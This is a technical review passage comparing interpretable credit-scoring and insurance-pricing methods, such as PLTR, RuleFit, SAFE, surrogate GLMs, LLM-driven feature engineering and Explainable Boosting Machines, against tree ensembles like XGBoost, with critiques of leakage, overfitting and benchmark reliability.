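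Suleri used a simulation with ten variables to test what happens when risk depends on three variables at once. PLTR was significantly better than logistic regression when the data contained only single thresholds or also contained pairs. When the data contained triples as well, PLTR's advantage was no longer significant, while XGBoost's still was. Suleri limited the number of conditions here too, so PLTR's lack of triples may not be the only cause.

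The Lending Club results need some care. The data included the inflation rate and other economic measures, and Suleri didn't reserve later years for testing, so models could learn which periods had many defaults and recognise those periods in the test data. One of PLTR's three most important features was a narrow range for the number of internet users in the borrower's state. That would be a strange reason for refusing a loan, and Suleri suspects that the feature stands in for something missing from the data.

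#### A test on later loans

In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) also used Lending Club data, but trained on loans up to July 2015 and tested on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. About 20% of the borrowers defaulted. The comparison models were XGBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a curve for each variable by boosting small trees on one variable at a time.

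With all 87 features, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.6653, XGBoost 0.6687 and the EBM 0.6744. XGBoost beat logistic regression by only 0.0034, compared with 0.122 in Suleri's samples from the same lender. The different variables and stricter test probably explain much of this difference, though Schwartz and colleagues also say they did not tune their models extensively.

They then ranked the features by their Shapley values in XGBoost and trained the EBM and PLTR on the top few. Using more than ten features hardly improved the results. The EBM did at least as well as XGBoost throughout, but PLTR was less accurate than both. Schwartz and colleagues show PLTR's results only in a graph, so its exact shortfall is unclear.

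These data contained little for PLTR's pair rules to capture. Adding as many as nine interactions to the EBM raised its F1 score, a measure of how well a model identifies defaulters, by at most 0.4%. In one interaction, people with high incomes and small loans appeared riskier than people with low incomes and large loans. An automatic search for pairs can turn up patterns like this, and someone at the lender has to decide whether to believe them.

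This is the most realistic of the later tests, and its result is discouraging for PLTR, though it doesn't show that threshold rules fail in general. The gap was so small that a lender could reasonably have kept the plain logistic regression.

### RuleFit

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008, takes its rules from an existing ensemble instead of growing a tree for every pair. Every branch of every tree becomes a yes-no feature, which equals 1 if a borrower meets all the conditions on the way to that point. The model adds up the rules r and the raw variables:

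$$F(x)=a_0+\sum_k a_k\,r_k(x)+\sum_j b_jx_j,\qquad r_k(x)=\prod_{j}\mathbb{1}(x_j\in s_{jk})$$

Here s is the range of values that rule k allows for variable j. A tree with four final groups gives six rules, one for each final group and one for each of the two groups after the first split. Five hundred such trees give 3,000 rules, and a lasso then removes most of them.

RuleFit can use rules with three or more conditions, which PLTR leaves out. But it can use only the combinations that appear in its ensemble's trees, while PLTR checks every pair. In Suleri's loan samples, these differences had little effect when all models had to be as simple as the logistic regression. RuleFit's AUC was 0.811 with rules from boosted trees and 0.806 with rules from a forest, against PLTR's 0.813. When Suleri allowed about six times as many conditions, the boosted version of RuleFit overtook all forms of PLTR,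 which had stopped improving because their rules can't get any longer.

Rules also describe gradual effects badly. If risk falls smoothly as income rises, a model needs many rules to approximate the curve. In *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring*, De Lange, Bogaert and colleagues (2025) combined rules with splines, using these smooth curves for gradual effects and rules for the rest. They report that this approach predicts better than conventional rule ensembles and competes with the most accurate models, particularly on data with many numerical variables.

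### Feeding the leaves to a regression

A more radical method keeps all the leaves (final groups) of a boosted model. In 2014 Xinran He and colleagues at Facebook used it to predict clicks on advertisements. They trained boosted trees, recorded which leaf each case reached in every tree, and gave these leaves to a logistic regression as yes-no features. With 500 trees of eight leaves, there are 4,000 features, and 500 of them equal 1 for each case. The combination predicted clicks over 3% better than either the trees or the regression alone.

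With this method, a linear model can always match a boosted one, given enough features. If each leaf's weight equals the value that the boosted model assigns to it, the regression reproduces the boosted model exactly, and refitting the weights may improve it. But a sum of 500 leaf weights is as hard for a lender to explain as a sum of 500 trees. It is more useful to know how few rules a lender needs to keep most of the accuracy.

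### Extracting a handful of rules

Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, try to answer this question directly. Their software searches a trained ensemble for the best set of, say, ten rules and recalculates their weights. It can also shorten rules. If the first two conditions of a five-condition rule provide most of its predictive power, the software can keep just those two. The original RuleFit also includes those two conditions as a separate candidate rule, but the researchers treat it as selecting only full-length branches.

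Finding the exact best set of rules is hard because there are so many ways to choose ten rules from thousands. The researchers wrote a specialized algorithm that took just under an hour on 10,000 records and an ensemble with 10,000 possible rules. General-purpose commercial software had not finished after three hours, even on a much smaller problem. An approximate version of the algorithm takes minutes and can compare models of many sizes.

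They tested the method on 25 data sets, measuring accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. With ten rules, R² was typically about 10% lower than the full ensemble's. Rules extracted from trees up to five splits deep had an R² about 20% higher than rules from the best competing method. For trees up to three splits deep, the advantage was 8%, presumably because there was less to cut.

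In one example, models predicted how long 21,023 patients would stay in intensive care. A linear model with a lasso had an R² of 0.19, and a boosted model of 1,000 trees had an R² of 0.32. Ten rules taken from the boosted model had an R² of 0.31, which closed 92% of the gap. The rules fit into a table like a scorecard, and one of them adds 1.65 days to the predicted stay of patients on a ventilator who breathe fast and have no metastatic cancer.

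This is a better result than PLTR has achieved against boosting on loans, but the tasks differ. Liu and colleagues predicted quantities, such as days or incomes, and did not test loan default, where the outcome is yes or no and often rare. Several of the ten hospital rules have three conditions, which suggests that limiting rules to two conditions, as PLTR does, can reduce accuracy.

### Keeping the trees outside the regression

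Kanziga and colleagues leave the scorecard, a binned logistic regression, unchanged. They train boosted trees on its errors and add part of the trees' output to the predicted probability. This correction gets more weight when the regression's prediction is uncertain (near 50%).

On the Taiwanese data, this hybrid had an AUC of 0.776, level with XGBoost and 0.057 above the binned regression. The lender can see how large the correction is for each applicant, but needs Shapley values or a similar method to explain where it came from. For 65% of the Taiwanese borrowers, the correction made up more than 30% of the combined size of the two parts.

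The researchers also used the method to predict who has a bank account, with survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The hybrid closed about 79% of the gap between the regression and XGBoost. But the correction exceeded the 30% mark more often for some groups than for others, with a difference of 18 percentage points between rural and urban respondents and 32 points between people with at most primary schooling and those with more. If a lender used such a model to decide on loans, refusals could be hardest to explain when the applicants had the least schooling.

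## Can an automatic search find the missing features?

Software can find useful thresholds for a linear model by taking them from a trained ensemble. In motor insurance, this has brought GLMs to within an average of 0.64% of boosting's deviance. Interactions are harder to find, and programs that try thousands of candidate features often make predictions worse. Language models can propose sensible features from variable names, but the broadest comparison of such methods contains implausible XGBoost results, so it can't show how much of the accuracy gap they close.

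### Thresholds from a black box

PLTR finds its cut-offs by growing small trees. SAFE (surrogate-assisted feature extraction) takes them from a model that is already accurate, such as a boosted ensemble. People often call such a model a black box because they can't follow how it reaches a prediction. *SAFE ML* appeared in *SAFE ML* (2019) as a first outline, and Alicja Gosiewska, Anna Kozak and Przemysław Biecek published the full method in *Simpler is better* (2021). It has four steps:

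1. Train the black box on the raw variables.
2. For each value of a variable, such as loan duration, compute the partial dependence (the average prediction if everyone had that value).
3. Cut the resulting curve where its level changes, with a penalty that limits the number of cuts. For a categorical variable, merge the categories with similar average predictions.
4. Turn each segment into a yes-no feature and fit a logistic regression to the actual outcomes.

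The result is an ordinary binned regression with bins suggested by a black box. *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, includes an example using a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applicants. SAFE split loan duration at 12 and 30 months. Compared with the shortest loans, the log-odds of being a bad risk were 0.58 higher for the middle group and 1.11 higher for the longest, an increase that triples the odds. The SAFE regression had 25 coefficients and an AUC of 0.79, compared with 49 coefficients and an AUC of 0.78 for the plain version.

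That result came from one division of the data into training and test sets. Over all ten divisions, the plain regression averaged 0.79, boosting 0.78 and SAFE 0.77, so there was no gap to close.

Gosiewska and Biecek tested models on 30 public data sets. Tuned boosting beat plain logistic regression by at least 0.05 AUC on six of them, none of which concerns lending.

| Data set | Plain logistic | Boosted trees | SAFE | Share of the gap closed |
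|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 78% |
| electricity | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 65% |
| eeg-eye-state | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 65% |
| madelon | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 44% |
| gina_agnostic | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 7% |
| mozilla4 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0% |

SAFE can therefore close much of a large gap, but a lender can't rely on it to do so. It beat the plain regression on nine of the 30 data sets, tied on six and did worse on 15. Its average AUC was 0.826, against 0.836 for the plain regression and 0.864 for boosting. The lower average comes from two data sets, where cutting and merging probably discarded information that the plain regression had used.

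Gosiewska and Biecek found no significant difference in AUC between SAFE and the black boxes. But they did not pair the results by data set in their test, so the large differences between data sets could easily hide a consistent loss.

The boosted trees in this experiment had only one split each, so they couldn't represent interactions either. Deeper trees might have widened the gap. SAFE treats each variable separately, so it can miss patterns that depend on how variables combine. In an artificial puzzle called monks-problems-1, the outcome depends partly on whether two variables match. A support vector machine, another flexible model, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on it, but the regression using features SAFE took from that model reached only 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the plain regression.

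### Surrogate GLMs for insurers

Insurers' versions of this idea add interactions. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, start with a boosted model of claim counts and compute its partial dependence on each variable. Their software then groups values with similar partial dependence, and for a variable such as age it joins only neighbouring values. It chooses the number of groups k that minimises

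$$\sum_q w_q\,(z_q-\tilde z_q)^2+\lambda\log_{10}k$$

Here z is the partial dependence at value q, z̃ is the average for its group, and w is the share of policyholders with that value. The first term measures the detail lost by grouping, and the second penalises extra groups.

Suppose four equally common vehicle types have partial dependences of 0.10, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.16 claims a year. With a λ of 0.001, the penalized error is 0.00065 for one group, 0.00033 for two and 0.00060 for four, so the software makes two groups. With a λ of 0.01, a single group has the lowest penalized error, so the variable drops out of the model. The researchers choose λ by using cross-validation to test how well the finished GLM predicts actual claims.

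The software uses the H-statistic to shortlist pairs of features that may interact. For each pair, it subtracts the two features' separate partial dependences from their joint partial dependence and groups the remainder into categories. The final GLM contains only categorical features, so an insurer can file it as a table.

| Portfolio | Policyholders | GLM's deviance above boosting's | Variation in boosted predictions captured |
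|---|---|---|---|
| Australian (ausprivauto) | 67,856 | 0.10% | 86% |
| Belgian liability | 163,210 | 0.49% | 94% |
| freMPL | 137,254 | 1.80% | 91% |
| French liability (freMTPL) | 677,925 | 0.92% | 78% |
| Norwegian (norauto) | 183,999 | 0.03% | 99% |
| pricingame | 99,859 | 0.48% | 93% |

The Norwegian GLM needs only 11 coefficients besides the constant. One of them shows that drivers with an 8,000-kilometre limit file 47% as many claims as otherwise identical drivers with no limit.

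These losses are small, but sometimes so is the gap itself. The study did not include an ordinary GLM fitted to the claims, so the share of the gap closed has to be estimated using another study's results. In Chevalier and Côté's tests, CatBoost's deviance was 5.9% below a plain GLM's on the French liability data and 0.8% below on the Belgian data. If those gaps applied here, the surrogate would close about 85% of the French gap and 40% of the Belgian one. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different boosting programs and prepared the data differently. Henckaerts and colleagues also do not describe a separate test set, so the losses on new policies could differ.

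Individual predictions can still differ a lot. For one invented high-risk driver in the Belgian portfolio, the GLM predicted 0.386 claims a year, 36% more than the 0.285 predicted by boosting.

Lindholm and Palmquist (2024), in *Black-box guided generalised linear model building with non-life pricing applications*, focus more on predicting claims than on copying the black box. They also begin with partial dependence, but fit a small regression tree to actual claims to decide which groups to keep. They use cross-validation to remove distinctions that don't help on held-back data, and a lasso penalty to shrink the final GLM further. They report that the GLMs have few parameters and predict almost as well as boosting on real insurance data.

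Their groups need not contain neighbouring values. If the black box gives 20-year-old and 80-year-old drivers the same partial dependence, both can go into one category. The model then needs one fewer coefficient, but an insurer may find the category odd to present in a tariff. Lindholm and Palmquist also point out that partial dependence adds little when it always rises or always falls as the variable increases. It then puts the values in the same order as the variable, or the reverse, so the analyst could cut the variable at chosen percentiles instead.

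### Using a neural network to rank interactions

An insurer with an existing tariff may prefer to add one interaction rather than rebuild the GLM. In *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*, Havrylenko and Heger (2022) train a neural network to correct the GLM's predictions. The correction starts at zero, so anything the network learns was missing from the GLM.

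They then rank pairs of variables by the network's weights. At each unit in the first layer, which combines the inputs, a pair's score is the smaller of the two variables' weights, ignoring signs, times a measure of the unit's influence on the prediction. If the weights are 0.9 for vehicle age and 0.2 for fuel type and the influence is 5, the score is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The score uses the smaller weight because a unit that gives no weight to one variable can't combine the two. They add each pair's scores over all the units to get the ranking.

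Finally, the researchers freeze the GLM, add each of the top pairs in turn, and compare the fit. They use the network only to find candidate pairs, so the insurer still ends up with a GLM.

They first tried this on two million simulated policies, with two real interactions missing from the GLM. The method ranked these first and second. Adding the first reduced the test deviance from 0.3314 to 0.3134, which closed 68% of the gap to the network's 0.3049. Adding the second as a simple product didn't reduce the deviance further, but it fell to 0.3104 when they squared one of the variables, as in the formula that had generated the data. The analyst must therefore find the right form for an interaction as well as the right pair of variables.

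On the French liability data, one added interaction reduced the deviance from 0.3749 to 0.3696, which closed 47% of the gap to the network (0.3636) but only 17% of the gap to a boosted model (0.3431). All ten candidate pairs gave the same deviance, 0.3696. Ten different interactions are unlikely to help equally, so some of the gain may come from something the ten refitted models share, such as a change in the overall level of predictions.

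The choice of interaction also depended on the measure used. Bonus-malus level (a score based on past claims) with region came first on one common measure of fit, while vehicle age with fuel type came first on another that penalises extra coefficients more heavily. The network's top pair ranked only fifth on the H-statistic, calculated on a boosted model. An insurer could use the ranking to save time, but someone still has to decide which interaction makes sense.

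### Generating and testing candidates

Other programs build new features without first using a black-box model. AutoFeat generates a large pool of transformed variables, including powers, products and trigonometric functions, and keeps a subset that improves the model. OpenFE builds candidate features step by step and discards weak ones in two rounds.

The number of candidate features grows very quickly. With 20 variables, taking the sum, difference, product and both ratios of each pair gives 950 new features. Combining all 970 features in the same way gives over two million more. The first 950 include sensible features, such as debt divided by income, but also ones with no clear meaning, such as age minus the number of credit cards.

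Language models can narrow the search because they can make some use of what the variables mean. CAAFE gives a language model a description of the data and the prediction task, and prompts it to write code that computes a new feature. FeatLLM gives the model a few labelled cases and prompts it for rules that separate the classes. OCTree gives the model feedback on how earlier features performed, as a decision tree written out as text.

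Han, Park and Lee (2025), in *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration*, introduced a fourth method, REFEAT. It prompts a language model to propose features using six sets of instructions, each based on a type of reasoning, such as looking for possible causes of the outcome or drawing analogies with known formulas. The language model may propose thresholds and combined conditions. Over 20 rounds, the program increasingly favours the type of reasoning that has worked best, and it keeps the ten features with the largest gains on validation data.

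Han and colleagues tested the methods on 59 public data sets. The table shows the gains for linear and logistic regression as the relative increase in accuracy or reduction in error.

| Method | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| AutoFeat | −13.99% | 0.89% |
| OpenFE | −3.06% | 0.03% |
| CAAFE | 1.74% | 0.37% |
| FeatLLM | 1.59% | 0.00% |
| OCTree | −0.22% | −0.11% |
| REFEAT | 5.66% | 1.23% |

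REFEAT's median gain is small, and a few large successes raise its mean. On data on the medical costs of 1,338 people, it proposed a feature for smokers with a high body mass index. REFEAT's features reduced the linear model's error by 46%. On the German loan data, its features left logistic regression's accuracy at 70.5%.

### Do these features close the gap to XGBoost?

Han and colleagues also report results for XGBoost. Across 50 of their classification data sets, XGBoost on the raw variables was more accurate than plain logistic regression on 19. Logistic regression with REFEAT's features matched or beat XGBoost on 10 of those 19.

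This count means very little because the XGBoost figures are implausible. On 18 of the 50 data sets, XGBoost and logistic regression have the same accuracy to four decimal places. One of these, connect-4, has 67,557 records, so two such different models would almost never tie exactly. On the electricity data, the two accuracies are 75.70% and 75.67%, whereas Gosiewska and Biecek found that boosting led by 0.17 in AUC on a data set of the same name. XGBoost can fit linear terms instead of trees, which would explain the pattern, but the paper says it used the default settings.

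More credible evidence comes from medicine. In *MedFeat* (2026), a language model proposes features using information about the prediction model that will use them. On one task, predicting patients' discharge, these features raised the AUC of logistic regression by 2.7% and that of XGBoost by 0.4%. If the AUCs had started at 0.80 and 0.83, for example, they would have risen to 0.822 and 0.833, and the gap would have shrunk from 0.030 to about 0.012. This fits the expectation that trees need engineered thresholds and interactions less than linear models do.

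Recent studies involving loans have mostly tested whether new features help models that are already flexible. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) includes 45,000 loan applications, but it compares results using XGBoost and a neural network. Those models predict whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it.

The differences between methods are often small, too. On one data set in *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), XGBoost scored 77.0 with CAAFE's features, 76.5 with OCTree's and 78.5 with the paper's own. The scores varied by 1.2 to 3.1 points from run to run, so this ranking could easily change.

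### Overfitting, leakage and memorised data

A search that tries enough features will find some that appear to work by chance. Suppose a lender tests 1,000 worthless features on 200 past applicants, and each feature reverses the model's prediction for ten of them at random. Each reversal is equally likely to correct a mistake or create one. The chance that at least nine of a feature's ten reversals correct mistakes is 11 in 1,024, so about 11 of the 1,000 features will appear to raise accuracy by at least 4 percentage points. A program that keeps the ten best features would choose from these, and none would improve predictions for new applicants.

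The lender therefore needs a third set of data, used in neither the search nor the selection and preferably from a later period. Surrogate GLMs need the same check, because both the black box and the cut-offs may have fitted noise. Suleri's correction for PLTR, which takes the rules from one half of the data and the weights from the other, should help here too.

Han and colleagues attribute the poor average results of AutoFeat and OpenFE to overfitting on small data sets. But some failures look more like software errors. With OpenFE's features, logistic regression's accuracy on a data set about cars fell from 90% to 4%, far worse than random guessing among the data's four classes.

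Leakage is a different problem, where a feature contains information the lender won't have when it makes the decision. In a file of old loans, the amount repaid so far divided by the amount borrowed predicts default extremely well, but a new applicant has repaid nothing. Group averages can leak too. If only one past borrower lived in a certain postcode, the postcode's default rate is that borrower's own outcome. REFEAT forbids formulas that use the outcome column, which rules out the postcode default rate but not the repayment ratio.

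An automatic search makes leakage more dangerous because it favours whichever features predict best, including any that leak the outcome. Implausibly large gains are a warning sign. With AutoFeat's features, XGBoost's reported accuracy on 500 dress sales records rose from 58% to 84%, while no other method exceeded 66%. That gain seems more likely to come from leakage or a scoring mistake than from better features.

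Language models add the risk that they were already trained on the data. People have published online tutorials on public data sets for years, so a model may reproduce a feature that someone else found using the records in the test set. The medical cost data seem to be those in Brett Lantz's textbook *Machine Learning with R*, which adds the same combination of smoking and obesity to a linear regression.

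Han and colleagues checked for this by showing the language model some rows from each data set and asking it to reproduce the next one. When the model generated features without guidance on how to reason, they tended to help more on the data sets it reproduced better, but the correlation was only 0.24, which could be chance with fewer than 60 data sets. The test also detects only memorised rows, and a model could have learned which features work without being able to reproduce the rows.

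A lender's private records avoid most of this problem, but they may give the language model less information, especially if the columns have names like "var_117". Published gains may not be reproducible. *FAMOSE* (2026) left out LLM-FE, a rival language-model method, because LLM-FE's code contained wrong descriptions of the data and a faulty preparation step. The paper's best attempt to reproduce LLM-FE did significantly worse than CAAFE.

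## Do additive models do better than engineered features?

Additive models usually do better than engineered features, at least when those features are powers and products of the raw variables. An additive model learns a curve for each variable from the data, and newer versions also learn the effects of some pairs of variables. In one test on house prices, learned curves closed 76% of the accuracy gap between a linear model and XGBoost, and adding products of pairs raised this to 95%. Additive models can be less accurate than ensembles when the outcome depends on three or more variables at once. Analysts still have to build ratios and summaries of payment history themselves.

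### Reading a prediction off curves and tables

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced the generalised additive model in the 1980s. It replaces each weighted variable in a regression with a curve f, and the version with pairs also adds a table or surface for each pair of variables in a list P:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)\in P}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

An additive model with no pairwise interactions is an ordinary logistic regression if every curve is a straight line, and a binned scorecard if every curve is a few flat steps.

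Suppose a lender's model has a constant of −2.5 and two curves. The curve for credit utilisation is at −0.6 for someone using 10% of their limit, 0 at 50% and 0.5 at 85%. The curve for missed payments is at −0.2 for none and 0.5 for one. The model also has one pair table:

| | No missed payments | One or more |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation up to 70% | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Utilisation above 70% | −0.10 | 0.40 |

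An applicant with 85% utilisation and one missed payment has log-odds of −2.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = −1.1, or a 25% chance of default. Without the pair table, the figure would be 18%. Someone with the same utilisation and no missed payments has a 9% chance.

The lender needs no separate explanation software, because the curves and the table are the whole model. Greenwell, in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, calls such explanations exact, unlike after-the-fact approximations. But to write a refusal notice, the lender must still decide how to divide the 0.4 between utilisation and missed payments. Shapley values have the same problem with interactions.

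Different combinations of curves and tables can also give the same predictions. For example, raising the utilisation curve by 0.1 everywhere above 70% and lowering both cells in the table's above-70% row by 0.1 would leave every prediction unchanged. Analysts can remove this ambiguity by requiring each row and column of the table to average zero across borrowers.

### How the Explainable Boosting Machine learns its curves

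Microsoft's Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is the best-known program for fitting such models. It is a form of gradient boosting in which each small tree uses only one variable. The software cycles through the variables many times, adding a fraction of each tree's correction to the curve for that tree's variable. The trees for utilisation add up to a single step-shaped curve, so the software can store the curve as a table and discard the trees.

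The software adjusts each variable's curve in turn, in small steps, so it divides the effect that correlated variables share between their curves. If it finished the utilisation curve before starting on card balances, it would attribute all of their shared effect to utilisation.

Next, the software freezes the curves and looks for pairs of variables to add. For each pair, it splits each variable at one point, which makes four groups, and measures how much of the remaining error their averages would remove. This rough test is fast enough to run on thousands of pairs. The software keeps the highest-ranked pairs, up to a number the analyst sets, and fits a table for each in rotation, as it did with the curves.

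An EBM can therefore adjust the shape of each curve for the effects of the other variables. Weight of evidence can't do this, because it sets the value for each range of a variable using only the default rate in that range. A regression can then scale these values by a single weight, but it can't change their relative sizes.

### With and without pairs

Flachaire and colleagues tested linear models, additive models and ensembles on the same data, so their results show how much the feature pairs add. Their method, GAM(L)A, combines learned curves with selected products, such as income times age. The table compares it with a linear model that has squares, cubes and products chosen by the same program at the same strictness.

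| Model | Boston house prices, squared error | Share of gap closed | Card applications, AUC | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear | 23.9 | – | 0.924 | – |
| Linear with squares, cubes and products | 15.5 | 60% | 0.985 | 85% |
| Additive, no pairs | 13.2 | 76% | 0.995 | 99% |
| GAM(L)A | 10.4 | 95% | 0.996 | 100% |
| XGBoost | 9.7 | 100% | 0.996 | 100% |

Other versions of GAM(L)A closed between 92% and 101% of the gap on house prices. None of the linear models with powers or products matched the plain additive model on either data set. The house price result is more informative, because a single threshold is almost enough to predict the outcome in the card data. However, the house price data has only 506 records.

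Choosing the right products of variables is difficult because a product of two variables can resemble a curve in one of them. GAM(L)A removes everything that curves can explain, first from the outcome and then from each candidate product, so that only what remains of a product can count as an interaction.

In a simulation with ten variables, five of the 45 possible products had a real effect. The selection program found 44% of the real ones using squares and cubes, and 85% using GAM(L)A's method, which also kept just over 1% of the false ones. Learned curves alone didn't help much, because the program found only 45% when the researchers removed the curves' effects from the outcome but not from the products. An analyst who tests products by hand could also remove the effects from both.

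GAM(L)A also predicted better than a random forest and XGBoost in this simulation, but the researchers had generated the data from curves and products, the form GAM(L)A assumes.

Pairs help much more in the French motor liability data than in the Belgian data, and they seem to help little in the available credit studies. On later Lending Club loans, for example, they barely improved the EBM.

### Benchmarks on many data sets

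*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of learned curves with engineered terms. It tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. On the 137 that involved predicting a quantity, the EBM ranked first. A lasso regression on powers and products was in the next group, with a neural additive model and a program that searches for short formulas. Plain linear models were in the last group.

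The polynomial regression also had many more terms than a plain regression, and it fell in the ranking when the researchers tested models on outcomes in a range missing from the training data. Judging by these results, automatically adding powers and products produces a model that is less accurate than an EBM and hard to read.

Differences were much smaller on the other 79 data sets, which had yes-or-no outcomes, as loan default does. The EBM kept a slight lead, but the results of most other methods, including logistic regression, overlapped. Logistic regression did relatively well when one variable clearly separated the two classes, much as current arrears do in many loan books. Billa and colleagues did not test polynomial terms on these data sets or tree ensembles on any data set, so their results can't show how much of the accuracy gap an EBM closes.

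Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven other methods, including tree ensembles such as random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost, on 20 data sets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for data in tables. Even without a strict trade-off, a readable model that matches the best ensemble on many data sets can still lose on others.

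A larger benchmark supports a similar conclusion. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model, built from smooth curves and all possible pairs of variables, on 300 data sets. The model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods, with accuracy comparable to XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. A version without pairs did less well. In early experiments, adding effects of three variables brought no significant improvement and took too much computing time.

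The researchers also cut regions out of the middle of 40 data sets, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing regions. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, probably because a smooth curve continues across a gap in the data, while a tree predicts the same value until the next split. Smooth curves could help a lender that has few past borrowers of a certain kind. An EBM may not have the same advantage, because its curves are also made of steps.

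The type of additive model seems to matter less than whether it includes interactions between pairs of features. *NODE-GAM* (2021) found that four types performed about equally well on medium-sized data sets, and that the best one varied by data set. On six larger data sets, its own neural version beat the EBM by up to 7%. Billa and colleagues think an earlier study rated the EBM too low because it switched off the pairwise interactions.

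### The FICO challenge

The best-known test of readable models in lending is a 2018 competition run by the credit scoring company FICO with Google and several universities. Participants received the FICO records on which Bücker and colleagues later built their scorecard. They had to build a black-box model that predicted who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and then explain it.

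Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University submitted a readable model instead. It groups related variables, such as those on late payments, into small risk scores and adds up the scores. The team won a special award from FICO, and a team from IBM won the competition with short sets of rules.

In a 2019 article, Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin wrote that the Duke team's black-box and readable models differed in accuracy by only about 1%, which was within sampling error. They took this as evidence for Rudin's general case against black boxes. The claim about sampling error is plausible, since with 2,000 people in a test set and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is about one percentage point.

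On the same data, Bücker and colleagues later found that a smooth regression beat the tree ensembles but did only slightly better than their hand-binned scorecard, so learned curves again added little to careful engineering.

The FICO data suit readable models particularly well. Many of the 23 variables are already engineered features, such as the percentage of accounts never paid late, and one is a summary score of the applicant's risk. That leaves few patterns for an ensemble to find. The competition's results are therefore weaker evidence of how readable models would perform for lenders that work with raw account transactions.

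### Effects of three or more variables

An additive model with pairwise terms can't fully represent an effect that needs three variables, but it may come close. Suppose the log-odds of default rise by 2 only for borrowers who combine high utilisation, recent arrears and a short credit history. If each of these applies to half of borrowers, independently of the others, the best additive model without pairwise terms captures 43% of the variation in log-odds. Adding the three pairwise terms raises this to 86%.

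If each condition applies to only a fifth of borrowers, the figures fall to 10% and 48%. An ensemble could therefore have the largest advantage on rare combinations of warning signs, though it would also have few defaults to learn from in those cases.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise concludes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by such higher-order interactions, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. In lending, these interactions probably dominate the Housing loans, for example, where PLTR's short rules left it well behind a random forest.

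The results in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) also fit this pattern. On 12 mostly medical data sets, the EBM had an average AUC of 0.853, against 0.838 for XGBoost. But ten of the 12 have fewer than 500 records, which is too few for an ensemble to learn complicated interactions reliably. On the largest, with 11,500 brain recordings and 178 variables, XGBoost scored 0.995 and the EBM 0.991. That difference is small, comes from a single data set, and may not be due to interactions the EBM missed.

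However, larger datasets don't always favor flexible models. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found that neural networks used to outperform additive models in AUC on data with more records and variables, but that this association was no longer significant in recent years.

### Restricted ensembles and hybrids

A lender can also build an additive model with ordinary boosting software by limiting the depth of the trees. If no path through any tree has more than two splits, each final group depends on at most two variables, so the whole ensemble is an additive model with pairs, however many trees it contains. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) tests a way of interpreting ensembles of shallow trees, one to five splits deep. Limiting depth doesn't limit the number of pairs, though, and with 20 variables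 a reader might have to examine all 190 possible pairs.

Krishnamoorthy uses a stricter rule that allows each raw variable in only one tree, so an auditor has to check only one tree to see how a variable is used. The software grows at most ten trees, discards their predictions and keeps only the groups. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty then gives each group a weight.

Krishnamoorthy measured the auditor's work by counting the conditions they would have to read to check the whole model. On a heart disease data set, the restricted ensemble had 75 conditions, the EBM 370 and XGBoost 1,247. The restricted ensemble was somewhat less accurate, with an average AUC of 0.830 across the 12 data sets, significantly below both XGBoost and the EBM. The study did not test plain logistic regression, so how much of the accuracy gap was closed is unknown.

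By the same count, an EBM can be harder to check than XGBoost. On a breast cancer data set with 30 variables, the EBM had 12,593 conditions and XGBoost had 1,478, because each step in each of the EBM's curves counts as a condition. The count overstates the work of reading an EBM, since a person can see the shape of a curve with hundreds of steps in one chart, but an auditor who has to verify every number would need to check every step.

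The hybrid by Kanziga and colleagues uses boosted trees to correct a scorecard's regression. The regression made up at least 90% of the combined size of the regression and the correction for only 6% of the Taiwanese card customers. Of these customers, 69.5% defaulted, compared with 12.5% of the group where the correction played the largest part. This looks reassuring, because the people a lender is most likely to refuse seem to get the most readable predictions.

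The researchers acknowledge that some of that pattern is arithmetic. When the correction adds 5 percentage points, the regression makes up 94% of the total if it predicts 80%, but only 67% if it predicts 10%. A lender that refuses everyone above a 15% risk would still have to explain many refusals that depended on the correction.

The trees also contribute little to the hybrid's better probabilities on the East African survey data. The hybrid's Brier score was 0.085, against 0.158 for the regression, but rescaling the regression's probabilities lowered its score to 0.088. The trees did improve the ranking, raising the AUC from 0.854 to 0.869.

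### What analysts still have to engineer

An EBM makes most manual binning unnecessary, and its pair search replaces much of the manual search for useful products of variables. But analysts still need to build features that combine many raw variables. Suppose a lender records monthly payments on cards, car loans and student loans separately. The ratio of total payments to income depends on four variables, so no set of pair tables can represent it exactly. If the analyst computes the ratio first, the model needs only one curve for it.

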